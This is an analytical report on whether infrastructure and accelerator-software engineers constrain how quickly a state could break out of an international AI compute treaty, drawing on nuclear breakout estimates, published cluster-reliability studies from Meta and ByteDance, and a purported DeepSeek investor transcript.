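# Infrastructure and accelerator-software engineers as a limit on national AI breakout

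## What breakout means and which engineers a large training run needs

In arms control, breakout is a state's move from activity that an agreement permits to building the weapon it forbids. In proposals to limit AI, it means that a state, openly or in secret, builds a more capable system than the agreement allows. Breakout time is the time from the decision to break out until the prohibited system exists. For AI, estimates usually depend on how many specialised chips the state has and how good its training methods are. But a state also needs engineers to keep those chips working together for weeks or months and to write the low-level code that makes them fast. The supply of people who can do this at the largest scale may be a separate limit, and one that differs by country. American engineers mostly know the software of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. China also has engineers who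 know Nvidia's software, but it needs people who can make Huawei's chips do the same work too.

### From centrifuges to chips

Breakout time became a familiar measure through the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The White House's April 2015 outline, *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, defined it as the time Iran would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. The estimate was then two to three months, and the deal aimed to extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years, by limiting the inputs. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, with only 5,060 of them enriching uranium, and its low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg.

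*Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute paper by Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency, estimates that enriching natural uranium for one weapon takes about 5,000 separative work units. Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges, each able to produce up to one unit a year, so it would have needed a little over half a year. Its stock of partly enriched uranium cut that to about three months. Heinonen says this time has to cover both detecting a violation and acting on it. Inspectors would catch an open violation within perhaps two weeks, but they could take three months to confirm a concealed one.

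A nuclear breakout estimate covers only the time needed to make the fissile material for a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) cites a leaked Israeli assessment that Iran could make this material in six months but would need about two years for a bomb. The estimates also depend on guesses about how fast Iran could reconfigure its centrifuges and how many would break in the process.

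A September 2026 proposal for an AI pause applied the idea to AI. Under it, states would set the limit on permitted AI far enough below the dangerous level that a violator would need two to three years to reach it. Dangerous AI here means AI that can improve itself without human help or that enables attacks with biological weapons. The aim is one year of warning, and the rest of the margin covers errors in the estimate. Those errors could be large, because a capable AI model helps its owners build the next one, whereas a stock of enriched uranium doesn't speed up the centrifuges. The two-to-three-year figure is therefore a judgement, and it would be hard to achieve. The proposal's guess is that self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, so a longer breakout time would require limiting each developer to fewer chips or deleting the strongest existing models.

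The proposal also assumes that a skilled team is available, which needs checking for AI. Estimates for Iran made much the same assumption with better reason, since US intelligence had concluded by 2007 that Iran had the technical competence to build a bomb.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains draft treaty text with a concrete cap on training, which helps to show what a violator would have to do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. It distinguishes pre-training, the long first stage on general data, from post-training, the shorter stage that shapes the model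 afterwards.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

An H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. The thresholds for chips and training compute complement each other. At half of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a small hidden cluster would be impractical. The draft also restricts research and would monitor the people able to do it.

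With a cluster of 10,000 H100s, 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 28 hours by the same calculation. A state that turned its declared data centres to forbidden work could pass the ceiling almost at once, so its breakout time would depend on how much more computation the dangerous system takes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in place shortens breakout time. Decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them might extend it to a decade or more. The group accepts the shorter time so that existing AI can stay in use, and relies on verification and the will to enforce.

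### Inside a large training run

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's accelerators are called GPUs (graphics processing units), after their original use, and Huawei's are called Ascend. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on an accelerator, such as multiplying two matrices. Engineers write kernels for Nvidia chips in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which comes with many libraries and tools. Huawei's equivalent for Ascend is CANN.

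A large training run uses thousands of accelerator chips, several to a server, computing in step. Different groups of chips process different slices of the training data. Because a large model does not fit on one chip, engineers also divide the model itself, by layers or within them. Each group calculates gradients, which indicate how the model's parameters should change to reduce errors on that group's slice. The groups then add up their gradients over the network, and every copy of the model takes the same update. This exchange is a collective communication, an operation in which many chips combine or redistribute data together, and no chip can go on until the slowest has finished. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on tracing faults in these operations, reports that they have to move gigabytes within hundreds of milliseconds.

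Because of that dependence, a single GPU failure can halt the entire job. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling training speed, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3. The run used 16,384 H100s for 54 days and had 419 unexpected failures, about one every three hours. After a failure, a person or a program finds the faulty machine, replaces it and reloads the last checkpoint, a stored copy of the training state. The chips then repeat the work they had done since that checkpoint.

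Each of these steps takes longer at scale. Checkpoints are so large that saving one at every training step is hard, and they often travel over a storage network with less capacity than the training network. Restarting a big job also requires re-establishing the groups in which the chips communicate. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, reports that this alone takes up to 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs, before the chips can load the model.

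Two ratios measure how well a run goes. Model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own calculations. Productive time is the share of elapsed time in which the run makes progress that it keeps; papers call it the effective training time ratio. *LayerCheck* (2026), a paper on cheaper checkpoints, gives it as

$$\text{productive time} = \frac{t_{\text{train}}}{t_{\text{train}} + t_{\text{checkpoint}} + t_{\text{recovery}}}$$

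Suppose a run fails after every three hours of work, saves a checkpoint every half hour, and takes 10 minutes to restart. Each failure loses 15 minutes of work on average, so the run keeps 165 minutes of every 190, or 87%, ignoring the time spent saving. If someone also needed 90 minutes to find each fault, the share would drop to 59%.

### Four jobs

The division of labour is easiest to see in a training run that its own engineers have documented. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company behind TikTok trains its models on Nvidia GPUs, and counts what went wrong over three months. It separates faults in the infrastructure from faults in the code that runs on it. The four jobs below divide the work more finely, but they are a simplification, and in a small team one person may hold several.

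A machine-learning researcher decides what model to train and what data to train it on. Most days, the researcher tests changes to the model's design or data on a small scale. During the main run, the researcher watches the loss, which measures the model's prediction error, and decides how to respond if it jumps, such as by skipping a bad batch of data or changing a setting. ByteDance's runs move from general text to a mix richer in science, code and mathematics, then to much longer documents, and each stage requires new decisions. Without a good researcher, the cluster may run perfectly but produce a mediocre model, or use several times the computation the model needed.

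The cluster reliability engineer assumes that something is always broken and responds to alerts about overheating GPUs, full disks and crashed operating systems. This engineer removes suspect machines, keeps tested spares ready and makes sure that recent checkpoints exist and will load. ByteDance estimates how many machines are likely to fail at once and keeps enough spares for 99% of cases, which came to four for a job on 1,024 machines. The worst faults produce no error message. A damaged chip can return wrong numbers, which collective communication then spreads to every other chip. ByteDance once ran more than eight hours of stress tests to look for such machines, and in its clusters Nvidia's own diagnostic tool catches only about 70% of these faults. If nobody does this job, the run stops every few hours and stays stopped while researchers read log files.

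Network engineers maintain the switches, cables and network cards that connect the machines. They track down links that drop out and come back, look for lost data, and test whether groups of machines exchange data at the speed they should. When an exchange fails, a collective communication can hang without an alert, leaving the chips idle while they wait for a message that never arrives. Wan and colleagues report that Nvidia's communication library by default times out only after 30 or 60 minutes, and the logs show nothing until then. A slow link is in some ways harder to find than a failed one, because every machine waits for it and all the readings drop together, so none of them shows which link is at fault.

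Kernel engineers make training code run faster on the chips. They first profile the code to record where the time in one training step goes. They may then fuse several kernels into one, so that intermediate results don't have to go to memory and back, or arrange for chips to send data while they calculate. A run can work without kernel engineers if standard libraries cover what it needs, but it will be slower, and the lost time adds up over months. ByteDance started two large runs with a plain version of the code and replaced it piece by piece during training. MFU rose to 1.25 times its starting level in a conventional model and to 1.58 times in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) but requires more traffic between chips. Wan and colleagues give only the ratios, and a low starting level makes the gain look larger. Kernels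 also account for only part of the gain, because the engineers retuned how they divided the model and when the chips communicated.

Reliability and network engineers together are the infrastructure engineers. Kernel engineers belong with the people who write compilers and communication libraries, the accelerator-software engineers.

These boundaries blur when something breaks, because the same symptom can come from code or infrastructure. In one month, ByteDance's larger jobs, those on more than 2,000 GPUs, had 62 illegal memory access errors, in which a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to. Faulty code caused 41 of them and the infrastructure caused 21. Of 26 hung jobs, the infrastructure caused 21 and code caused 5. One hang looked like a communication problem across six machines. The team replaced all six, restarted the job, and found after several days of background tests that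 two of them had defective GPU cores, so nobody could have assigned the fault to the right specialist on the first day.

The jobs also interfere with one another. Changes to code or data, many of them improvements, accounted for 17.3% of all incidents at ByteDance because each one required a restart. The company now holds non-urgent changes until the next failure and installs them while the run is already down. The mixture-of-experts run had less productive time than the conventional one, in part because the many custom optimisations that raised its MFU also led to more restarts and more rollbacks to older code.

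### Training time, and who can shorten it

The length of a training run follows from five quantities:

$$\text{training time} = \frac{\text{required FLOP}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{MFU} \times \text{productive time}}$$

This is Heinonen's centrifuge calculation with two more terms in the denominator. MFU is measured only while the run is making progress, because otherwise failures would be counted twice.

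A hypothetical run shows how much difference each job can make. It needs 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling in the MIRI draft, and uses 10,000 H100s. Each has a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the 8-bit figure that the draft's calculation implies. At 30% MFU and 90% productive time, the run takes 214 days. The table shows the effect of changing one quantity at a time.

| Change | Who mainly brings it about | Length of the run |
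|---|---|---|
| None | | 214 days |
| Productive time rises to 97% | Reliability and network engineers | 199 days |
| Productive time falls to 59% | Nobody does their job well | 327 days |
| MFU rises by a factor of 1.25 | Kernel engineers, with network engineers | 171 days |
| MFU rises by a factor of 1.58 | Kernel engineers, with network engineers | 136 days |
| Twice as many chips | Whoever pays for them | 107 days |
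| Required FLOP falls to a third | Researchers | 71 days |

Wan and colleagues report 97% as the best level in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, and they also report the two MFU factors. The 59% comes from the example above, in which every failure takes an hour and a half to find. That is a bad case, because most faults at ByteDance produce explicit errors and take between 2 and 15 minutes to locate.

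A team that already reaches 90% productive time has little left to gain there, while an inexperienced team has a lot to lose. MFU has more room to improve, because ordinary runs are well below its ceiling. Network engineers affect both, since a slow link lowers MFU and a failed one stops the run. Peak throughput depends on the chip and the number format. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic requires kernels that support it and a researcher who can keep training stable. The number of chips a state has depends on how many it can buy or seize, but a chip contributes only if infrastructure engineers can make it work with the others.

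Researchers work on the numerator, where no such ceiling is in sight. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend: the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third every year. A single invention, the transformer design behind current language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues want to ban research on algorithms for this reason. But this trend describes the whole field over a year, and a state in the middle of a breakout could not count on its own researchers to repeat it on demand.

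The formula covers only the main training run, much as nuclear breakout time covers only the production of enough fissile material for a weapon. AI breakout time also includes preparation before the run and post-training after it. To prepare, researchers run smaller experiments, and engineers assemble the cluster and get the training code to work on it, which can mean rewriting much of the code if the chip is unfamiliar. A shortage of engineers could delay a state by more months during preparation than during the run itself.

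## Four views on whether engineers are the bottleneck

People in the chip and AI industries disagree about whether engineers are the bottleneck. Some think engineers are scarce regardless of the chip supply, so a state with plenty of chips could still progress slowly. Others think the supply of chips sets the pace, and that people become skilled wherever they have enough chips to learn on. A third view is that the real obstacle is the software built up around Nvidia's chips, which a state can't get simply by hiring engineers. Still others expect AI systems to take over much of the work, which would make the number of human engineers matter less.

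These views are about companies competing in a market. Applying them to a state that breaks an agreement is an inference, and it works better for some views than for others.

### A leaked investor meeting

A purported transcript of a talk by Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is relevant to all four views. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company known for building strong models with little computing power, raised outside money for the first time in 2026. Liang spoke to investors online for almost four hours that May, and the text began circulating in China on 22 July. DeepSeek has not authenticated it.

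The Chinese technology site Huxiu published a long version, *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026), and warned that names and numbers may be wrong because speech-recognition software produced the text and an AI system then arranged it without marking who was speaking. Huxiu had not heard the recording. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026), in China's *National Business Daily*, reports that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the content, but that DeepSeek had not answered the newspaper's questions. Bloomberg had not verified the text either, but its report *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said DeepSeek had suspended its second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. That makes it more likely that he said something close to the published text, though it doesn't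 confirm any particular figure.

The published versions also differ. In the digest from the technology desk of the news site Phoenix, 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang says there is almost no gap in people between China and the United States. In the version from the business news site Jiemian, 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), he says the gap is not large, and adds a few sentences later that China's talent does trail America's overall.

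### Engineers as a scarce input

The case for treating engineers as a separate input starts from the partnership between Huawei and DeepSeek. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, an article for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, that "neither can do this alone." Huawei has its own Pangu models but no frontier laboratory that could prove its chips on the most demanding work. DeepSeek has the models but cannot buy the computing power it needs. Huawei therefore provides the chips and their basic software, and DeepSeek provides the models and the engineering that makes the chips useful for them. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of its programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, which Shan and Patel see as a product of this exchange.

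Huawei designed the Ascend chips and wrote CANN, so it presumably employs the people who know both best. If it still needs DeepSeek's engineers, then the work must also take knowledge of what frontier models require of the chips, such as handling the heavy traffic between chips in a mixture-of-experts model. Few people have had the chance to learn both the chips and the models.

Huawei's description of its own business fits this view. Guo Ping, who chairs its supervisory board, told newly hired graduates in 2026 that the goal in computing is to become Nvidia. According to the summary translated by Zhou (2026) in *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia*, he says Huawei's main advantage lies in helping customers build their models and in making any large model in the world run efficiently on its chips, more than in having models of its own. This work requires engineers to do a great deal of adaptation.

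Another Chinese chipmaker, Moore Threads, has set up an academy to teach people to use its products. Yicai's *Hard-Tech AI Leaders Post Earnings Beat* (2026) reports that the academy covers more than 200 schools and has attracted 450,000 developers. The company would be unlikely to make this effort if people who could program its chips were easy to find. However, most of those developers will never work on a frontier training run.

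Liang thinks that talent is not the bottleneck, but several of his remarks support the opposite view. In 界面新闻, he calls the stability of his team DeepSeek's greatest interest, and perhaps its only core one. He says the team will sooner or later reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) as long as it stays together. He also says that Alibaba and Tencent would pay several times as much as DeepSeek to serve the same models, because they lack its optimisations. DeepSeek publishes its models and offers to explain to competitors how to reproduce them, yet Liang worries that others will get details wrong and end up with worse results or higher costs. Alibaba and Tencent are rich and have large engineering staffs, so if he is right, the missing skill belongs to a particular team and doesn't spread easily. These remarks are mostly about serving finished models, which is a different job from training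 them.

He also says that when computing power is limited, a company that computes more efficiently can train a larger model. By the formula for training time, a team that doubles the product of MFU and productive time shortens training as much as a second cluster of the same size would.

For breakout, this would mean that a state needs the chipmaker's and the laboratory's engineers to work together, and that it could not quickly replace that group if it lost it. Shan and Patel don't go that far. They call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. They show that each company needs the other, but engineers can be indispensable without being in short supply, and only a shortage would slow a breakout.

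### Chips first, people after

Liang gives the fullest statement of the view that chips are the real limit. An investor asked him how many partners and teams could reproduce DeepSeek's models well, and where the industry needed more highly skilled people. Liang replied that every company may be short of talent now, but "there has never been a long-term shortage of any one type of person." He said such shortages end within two or three years because large numbers of people get trained, as happened when people first built websites and again when the internet needed server engineers. He recalled that pilots also seemed scarce more than a decade ago, and that shortage passed quickly even though pilots take a long time to train. He said the AI shortage had already eased a lot. The Low Down, a newsletter from Momentum Works, published his whole answer in English.

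Liang's answer, like the question, is about the whole industry, and it does not mention the people who keep a cluster of 10,000 chips running. People can learn web development on a cheap laptop, but they need access to a very large cluster to learn how one fails.

Elsewhere in the meeting, Liang himself attributes the gap in talent to a gap in chips. He says Chinese and American laboratories draw on much the same group of people. Some Chinese engineers go abroad and some stay, more or less at random, and those who leave are no cleverer. China also has a large population and new graduates every year. But Chinese companies have less computing power, so their people trail because they can run fewer experiments. In *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, an article for the news outlet Yicai, Zhang quotes him as saying that differences in models and applications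 have the same cause. Zhang adds that, according to the minutes, salaries are a relatively small share of AI companies' spending.

Liang's figures show how large he thinks the gap in chips is.

| Quantity | Liang's figure in the transcript |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's computing power in May 2026 | About 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips or the equivalent, most of them delivered in the previous month or two |
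| Ascend 950 chips that Huawei was making available to DeepSeek | About 16,000 |
| Active parameters in the largest models | About 800 billion |
| Active parameters in China's leading models | Tens of billions |
| Chips needed to train a model as large as the largest | About 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s |

Active parameters are those a model uses for each token, and the GB300 is a recent Nvidia accelerator. The last row covers only training, not the research before it. Huawei's 16,000 chips would be 8% of the 200,000. According to Zhang, Liang says DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even if it spent all its new funding, more than $7 billion, on computing power.

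He says China is held back by how many chips Huawei can make, not by the quality of its products. In his view, the Ascend 950 supernode, a group of accelerators linked closely enough to work as one machine, can fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. GameStar's *Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab*, a German report on the meeting, also quotes him as saying that it wouldn't matter if Huawei's version cost 50%, 100% or even 200% more. It takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and they arrive two years later. He would write off Huawei's chips over three years at most, against five for Nvidia's, because after that they use too much power for the work they do. He expects doubts about the software to be gone within a year.

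Liang also complains that China spreads its chips across far too many companies building the large general models on which other products depend. Perhaps three American companies build such models, and he expects the market to reduce the number of Chinese companies doing so to three or four.

If Liang is right, a state preparing a breakout should worry about chips and can expect the engineers to follow. A government could also order the concentration that he expects from the market, bringing the chips and experienced engineers together in one place. But Liang thinks a talent shortage lasts two to three years, which is also the breakout time that the September 2026 proposal for an AI pause aims for. Even a temporary shortage could therefore last for the whole breakout, unless the state had trained its engineers beforehand.

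### The software built up around CUDA

Engineers who write software for Nvidia's chips can build on a lot of existing work. Years of use have exposed many of the bugs in CUDA's libraries, and most published AI code is written for Nvidia chips. Even ByteDance, which employs its own specialists, relies on Nvidia's communication library and diagnostic tool. An equally good engineer who moves to another chip may have to write or repair software that CUDA users take for granted.

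On this view, the maturity of a country's software platform matters more than its number of engineers. Thousands of people can use a library once someone has written it, so a country with a mature platform could manage with few specialists. Hiring alone can't produce such a platform, because some bugs only turn up after many customers have tried many different models. The *South China Morning Post* has reported one researcher's estimate that switching from Nvidia's chips costs 50% or more in time and money. If that means half as much again, a project that would take a year on Nvidia's chips would take at least eighteen months after a switch.

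Moore Threads has built its strategy around this obstacle by making its chips and software highly compatible with CUDA, so that developers can bring over existing code at lower cost. Zhou Yuan, speaking for the company in Yicai, says it can now support most new models on the day they come out. When DeepSeek released its V4 model, some of Moore Threads' customers announced that they had it working before Moore Threads had adapted it. If engineers outside the company could do that with the CUDA skills they already had, then they had previously lacked a compatible platform. However, running a finished model is much easier than training one, and this is a company's account of its own product.

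Liang thinks this obstacle is disappearing, but he describes it much as Moore Threads' strategy implies. He says in 凤凰网科技 that many people believed Chinese chips were hard to use, and he expects them to change their minds over the next year. DeepSeek is buying Ascend 950s partly to help Huawei improve its ecosystem. Platforms mature in roughly this way, as a demanding customer uses them, finds out what is missing and helps to fill the gaps.

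These points aren't about breakout, but they extend to it fairly easily. A government can move a thousand engineers to a new site within weeks, but it can't order years of accumulated testing. The important work would then mostly happen before the decision to break out. A state whose companies had already worked on the platform in peacetime, for ordinary commercial reasons, would start with that work done. A rival with just as many engineers might still need an extra year or more.

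### AI systems as the engineers

Liang says that the protection CUDA gives Nvidia is disappearing fast, first because AI can now write code, so a chipmaker no longer needs as many programmers to build an ecosystem like Nvidia's. He also points to new tools such as TileLang, a programming language for kernels that lets an engineer describe an operation at a higher level and leaves more of the chip-specific detail to a compiler. Liang claims that DeepSeek could use it to rewrite all of Nvidia's kernels quickly, with a performance loss of 1% to 2% according to the minutes that Zhang saw. (Liang speaks of TileLang as DeepSeek's own, but according to the Phoenix digest, a team at Peking University developed it.) His last reason is commercial. Nvidia's computing business grew up alongside its graphics cards for games, but the market for computing cards is now larger, and he sees no need to keep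 the two tied together.

Guo Ping makes a related but weaker claim, according to Zhou's summary. He says that technology changes so quickly in the age of AI that advantages such as CUDA may erode, but he doesn't say that AI will write Huawei's kernels.

DeepSeek already uses its own models in this way, according to the transcript. Liang says in The Low Down that the main purpose of the next model is to help DeepSeek build the one after it, and that usefulness to customers comes second. He finds AI very useful but says it "isn't working autonomously yet, only in tandem with people".

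He also says the remaining obstacle is that current AI systems cannot learn continually. A new employee spends about two months getting to know a company and can then start work. If someone says "ask Wang to come over", the employee knows who Wang is. People would have to give an AI system all of that background each time, which Liang considers unrealistic. He says nobody in the world has found a working method for continual learning. Once somebody does, he expects AI to be able to do everything people can do, including developing its own successor.

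His example suggests that AI might take over some of the four jobs before others. An engineer can check a kernel's output against a known correct answer and measure its speed. Reliability work depends more on what a new employee learns in those two months: which machines have failed before, which alerts can usually be ignored, and whom to call about the cooling.

In the strongest version of this view, a state attempting breakout would have no shortage of engineers. It would run as many copies of a capable model as its chips allowed and put them to work on the cluster, with no need to train people for two or three years. The MIRI draft would let existing AI systems stay in use, so a violator would have them from the first day. Liang holds both this view and the view that chips are the limit. The two fit well because, if AI can write the software, a state can put its chips to use with less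 delay once it has them.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions of fact.

1. How much do reliability and network engineers add to a large run? If ordinary teams already reach most of the productive time that the best teams do, a shortage of experts costs little. The answer may depend on the chip, since a country that needs four chips in place of one has more parts that can break. If each chip failed as often as those in the Llama 3 run, Liang's 50,000 GB300s would have a failure about once an hour, and his 200,000 Ascend 950s about once every 15 minutes.

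2. What does Ascend demand of the people who train on it? Shan and Patel call its ecosystem mature, Liang gives it another year, and the researcher in the *South China Morning Post* puts a high price on switching. The amount of code that engineers have had to rewrite, and the time that actual training runs on Ascend have taken, should show who is closest.

3. How many of these engineers does a frontier run need, and how many does each country have? Liang may be right about the AI industry as a whole and still be wrong about a small speciality that people can learn only on very large clusters. But if a run needs just a few dozen specialists, even a small pool could be enough.

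4. Can AI systems do this engineering? Fast, correct kernels would remove much of the software obstacle. They would not show that AI can find a faulty cable in a cluster of 10,000 machines.

5. What would a compute cap or secrecy change? Huawei and DeepSeek can hire openly and publish their tools, and they can ask each other for help. A secret programme could do much less of that, and a cap might take away the large clusters on which engineers learn the work.

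## What reliability and network engineers add to a large run

The more chips a training run uses, the more often something interrupts it. If chips fail independently, their failure rates add up, so the mean time between interruptions, $M$, shrinks in proportion to the number of chips, $N$:

$$M = \frac{m}{N}$$

Here $m$ is the average time that one chip runs per interruption. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 lists 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours. (Wan and colleagues quote 2.78 hours for the same run, which would mean about 466 interruptions and so probably includes planned ones.) Meta's figures put $m$ at nearly six years. At that rate, Liang's 50,000 chips would have one interruption every 61 minutes.

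### How often large clusters fail

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule on 11 months of records from two Meta research clusters with 24,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs between them. On the larger cluster, the rule held well for jobs on 32 to 4,096 GPUs. By the same rule, a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours and one on 131,072 GPUs every 14 minutes.

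Meta has since trained on far more chips than those clusters had. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives failure data for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs and describes what changed when Meta tried three times as many. The table converts all these rates to a common unit, assuming eight GPUs per server.

| Cluster | Source | Failures per 1,000 GPUs per day | Time between failures at that rate on 50,000 GPUs |
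|---|---|---|---|
| Research cluster, 16,000 A100s | Kokolis and colleagues | 0.81 | 35 minutes |
| Research cluster, 8,000 A100s | Kokolis and colleagues | 0.29 | 98 minutes |
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | Meta's Llama 3 report | 0.47 | 61 minutes |
| Recurring job, about 32,000 GPUs | Salpekar and colleagues | 0.29 | 100 minutes |
| Training on 100,000 GPUs | Salpekar and colleagues | 0.80 | 36 minutes |

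The two research clusters share a design, but the larger one failed almost three times as often, perhaps because its jobs worked the GPUs harder. Its failure rate also varied sevenfold within a year. A driver bug caused most of the failures in late 2023, and a few servers with bad network links caused a spike the following summer.

The figure for 100,000 GPUs, one failure every 18 minutes, is less certain. Salpekar and colleagues call it an estimate in one place and production data in another. Scaling the failure rate of their own 32,000-GPU job to 100,000 GPUs would give one failure about every 50 minutes. Either a cluster spread over several buildings fails more often than expected from its size alone, or the two figures are counts of different things.

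Engineers can lower the failure rate, partly by finding the few servers that cause many of the failures. Kokolis and colleagues call these lemon nodes. They usually pass the routine health checks, which run every five minutes, then fail again under the next job. Meta's engineers identified 40 of them by looking at 28 days of each server's repair tickets, distinct error codes, removals from service and job crashes. Those in the larger cluster were 1.2% of its machines but affected 13% of its daily jobs. Removing the lemon nodes cut the share of large jobs that failed from 14% to 4%. Researchers had kept their own lists of servers to avoid, but these lists did not reliably identify the faulty ones.

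### What each failure costs

More frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a failure, but every save takes time too. If a save takes $w$ and the run saves at intervals of $\Delta$, the share of time that goes to saving and to repeating lost work is approximately

$$\frac{w}{\Delta} + \frac{\Delta}{2M}$$

because a failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the best interval:

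$$\Delta^* = \sqrt{2wM}$$

On the 50,000 GPUs with 61 minutes between failures, if a save takes 30 seconds, the best interval between saves is about 8 minutes. Saving and redoing lost work then take about 13% of the time. Restarting after each failure uses another 16% if it takes 10 minutes, or 5% if it takes 3 minutes, which leaves roughly 71% or 82% of the time for training. With a save time of 5 minutes, which Kokolis and colleagues used for Meta's research clusters, saving and redoing lost work alone would take about 40% of the time.

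The share of time lost to checkpoints grows with the square root of the number of chips, but the share lost to restarts grows in direct proportion, so restarts matter more as clusters get larger. If Liang's 200,000 Ascend 950s failed as often per chip as the Llama 3 GPUs, a 10-minute restart would use up two-thirds of the time between failures and checkpoints would take another quarter, leaving little time for training. Ascend's actual failure rate could be higher or lower.

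ByteDance has almost eliminated the time training loses to checkpoints. Its system saves after every training step by copying each machine's state to the memory of another machine, in the gaps when the network would otherwise be idle. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, each save delayed training by at most 0.04 seconds, and the run was less than 1% slower. If this worked as well on 50,000 GPUs, the 13% would fall to about 1%, and nearly all the remaining loss would come from restarts.

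### From a fault to a restart

Most of the work in a fast restart is finding the faulty machine. To detect faults, ByteDance's monitoring software checks network equipment every 30 seconds, GPUs every 10 seconds and the core of the operating system every 2 seconds. If a GPU disappears, the software immediately stops the job and removes the machine. Network faults often clear up by themselves, so the software waits for a second alert within about five minutes before acting on them.

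A hung job is harder to diagnose, because thousands of GPUs are waiting and nearly all of them are healthy. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that collects records of every collective communication from every GPU. It follows the chain of communications waiting on one another back to one that isn't waiting for any other, then checks that one for a GPU that never joined, or that joined and made no progress. The analysis takes less than 5 seconds for a job on 32,000 GPUs. The team deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in jobs on hundreds of GPUs, and the tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

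The same records can expose a slow GPU. Healthy GPUs arrive at an exchange early and wait for the slow one, which arrives last and so spends the least time there. Engineers therefore look for the GPU with the shortest total time in collective communication.

ByteDance sometimes removes a whole group of suspect machines without finding the exact faulty one, as in the hang where it replaced all six suspects. When a job stalls, its software compares what each process was doing, assumes that the majority is healthy, and removes the group of machines that the outliers have in common. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, this usually means removing eight machines, although only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues think this is worthwhile because leaving a few healthy machines idle for a while saves thousands of others from waiting for a diagnosis.

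Silent data corruption needs a different method, because the machine keeps running but returns wrong numbers. ByteDance runs a smaller version of the training job on separate groups of machines to see which group fails, then regroups the machines and repeats the test. Suppose 24 machines are numbered from 0 to 23. In the first round, each group has four consecutive machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. In the second round, each group contains every sixth machine, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 was in both failing groups, so it is the faulty one. This works if only one machine is bad, which is usual in ByteDance's experience.

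To compare repeated runs on a single server, Meta's engineers turn off every optimisation that could make results vary, train for a fixed number of steps, and check whether the saved models match. In one case, they noticed that 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million, and they traced them to the server that held them. In the 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions of this kind came from only seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. Automation handles most other faults well, so experienced people still spend much of their time on these, although they account for only 5.5% of interruptions.

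Once the faulty machine is removed, a tested spare with its software already loaded takes its place, and the job restarts from its last checkpoint. After a CUDA error, ByteDance takes 93 seconds on average to go from locating the fault to training again. The usual alternative, stress-testing the suspect machines, takes 518 seconds for the tests alone. When a loss turns into an invalid number, which may be a sign of silent corruption, ByteDance takes 71 minutes on average.

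With methods like these, Meta's 32,000-GPU job was productive 95% to 97% of the time. It failed about every 2.6 hours, so each failure took up between 5 and 8 minutes, including lost work.

Restarting after each failure stopped working at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the network connections took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. Even after a lot of optimisation, a restart took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that left 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. By that estimate, a cluster with three times as many GPUs as the 32,000-GPU job would do only about 1.4 times as much productive work.

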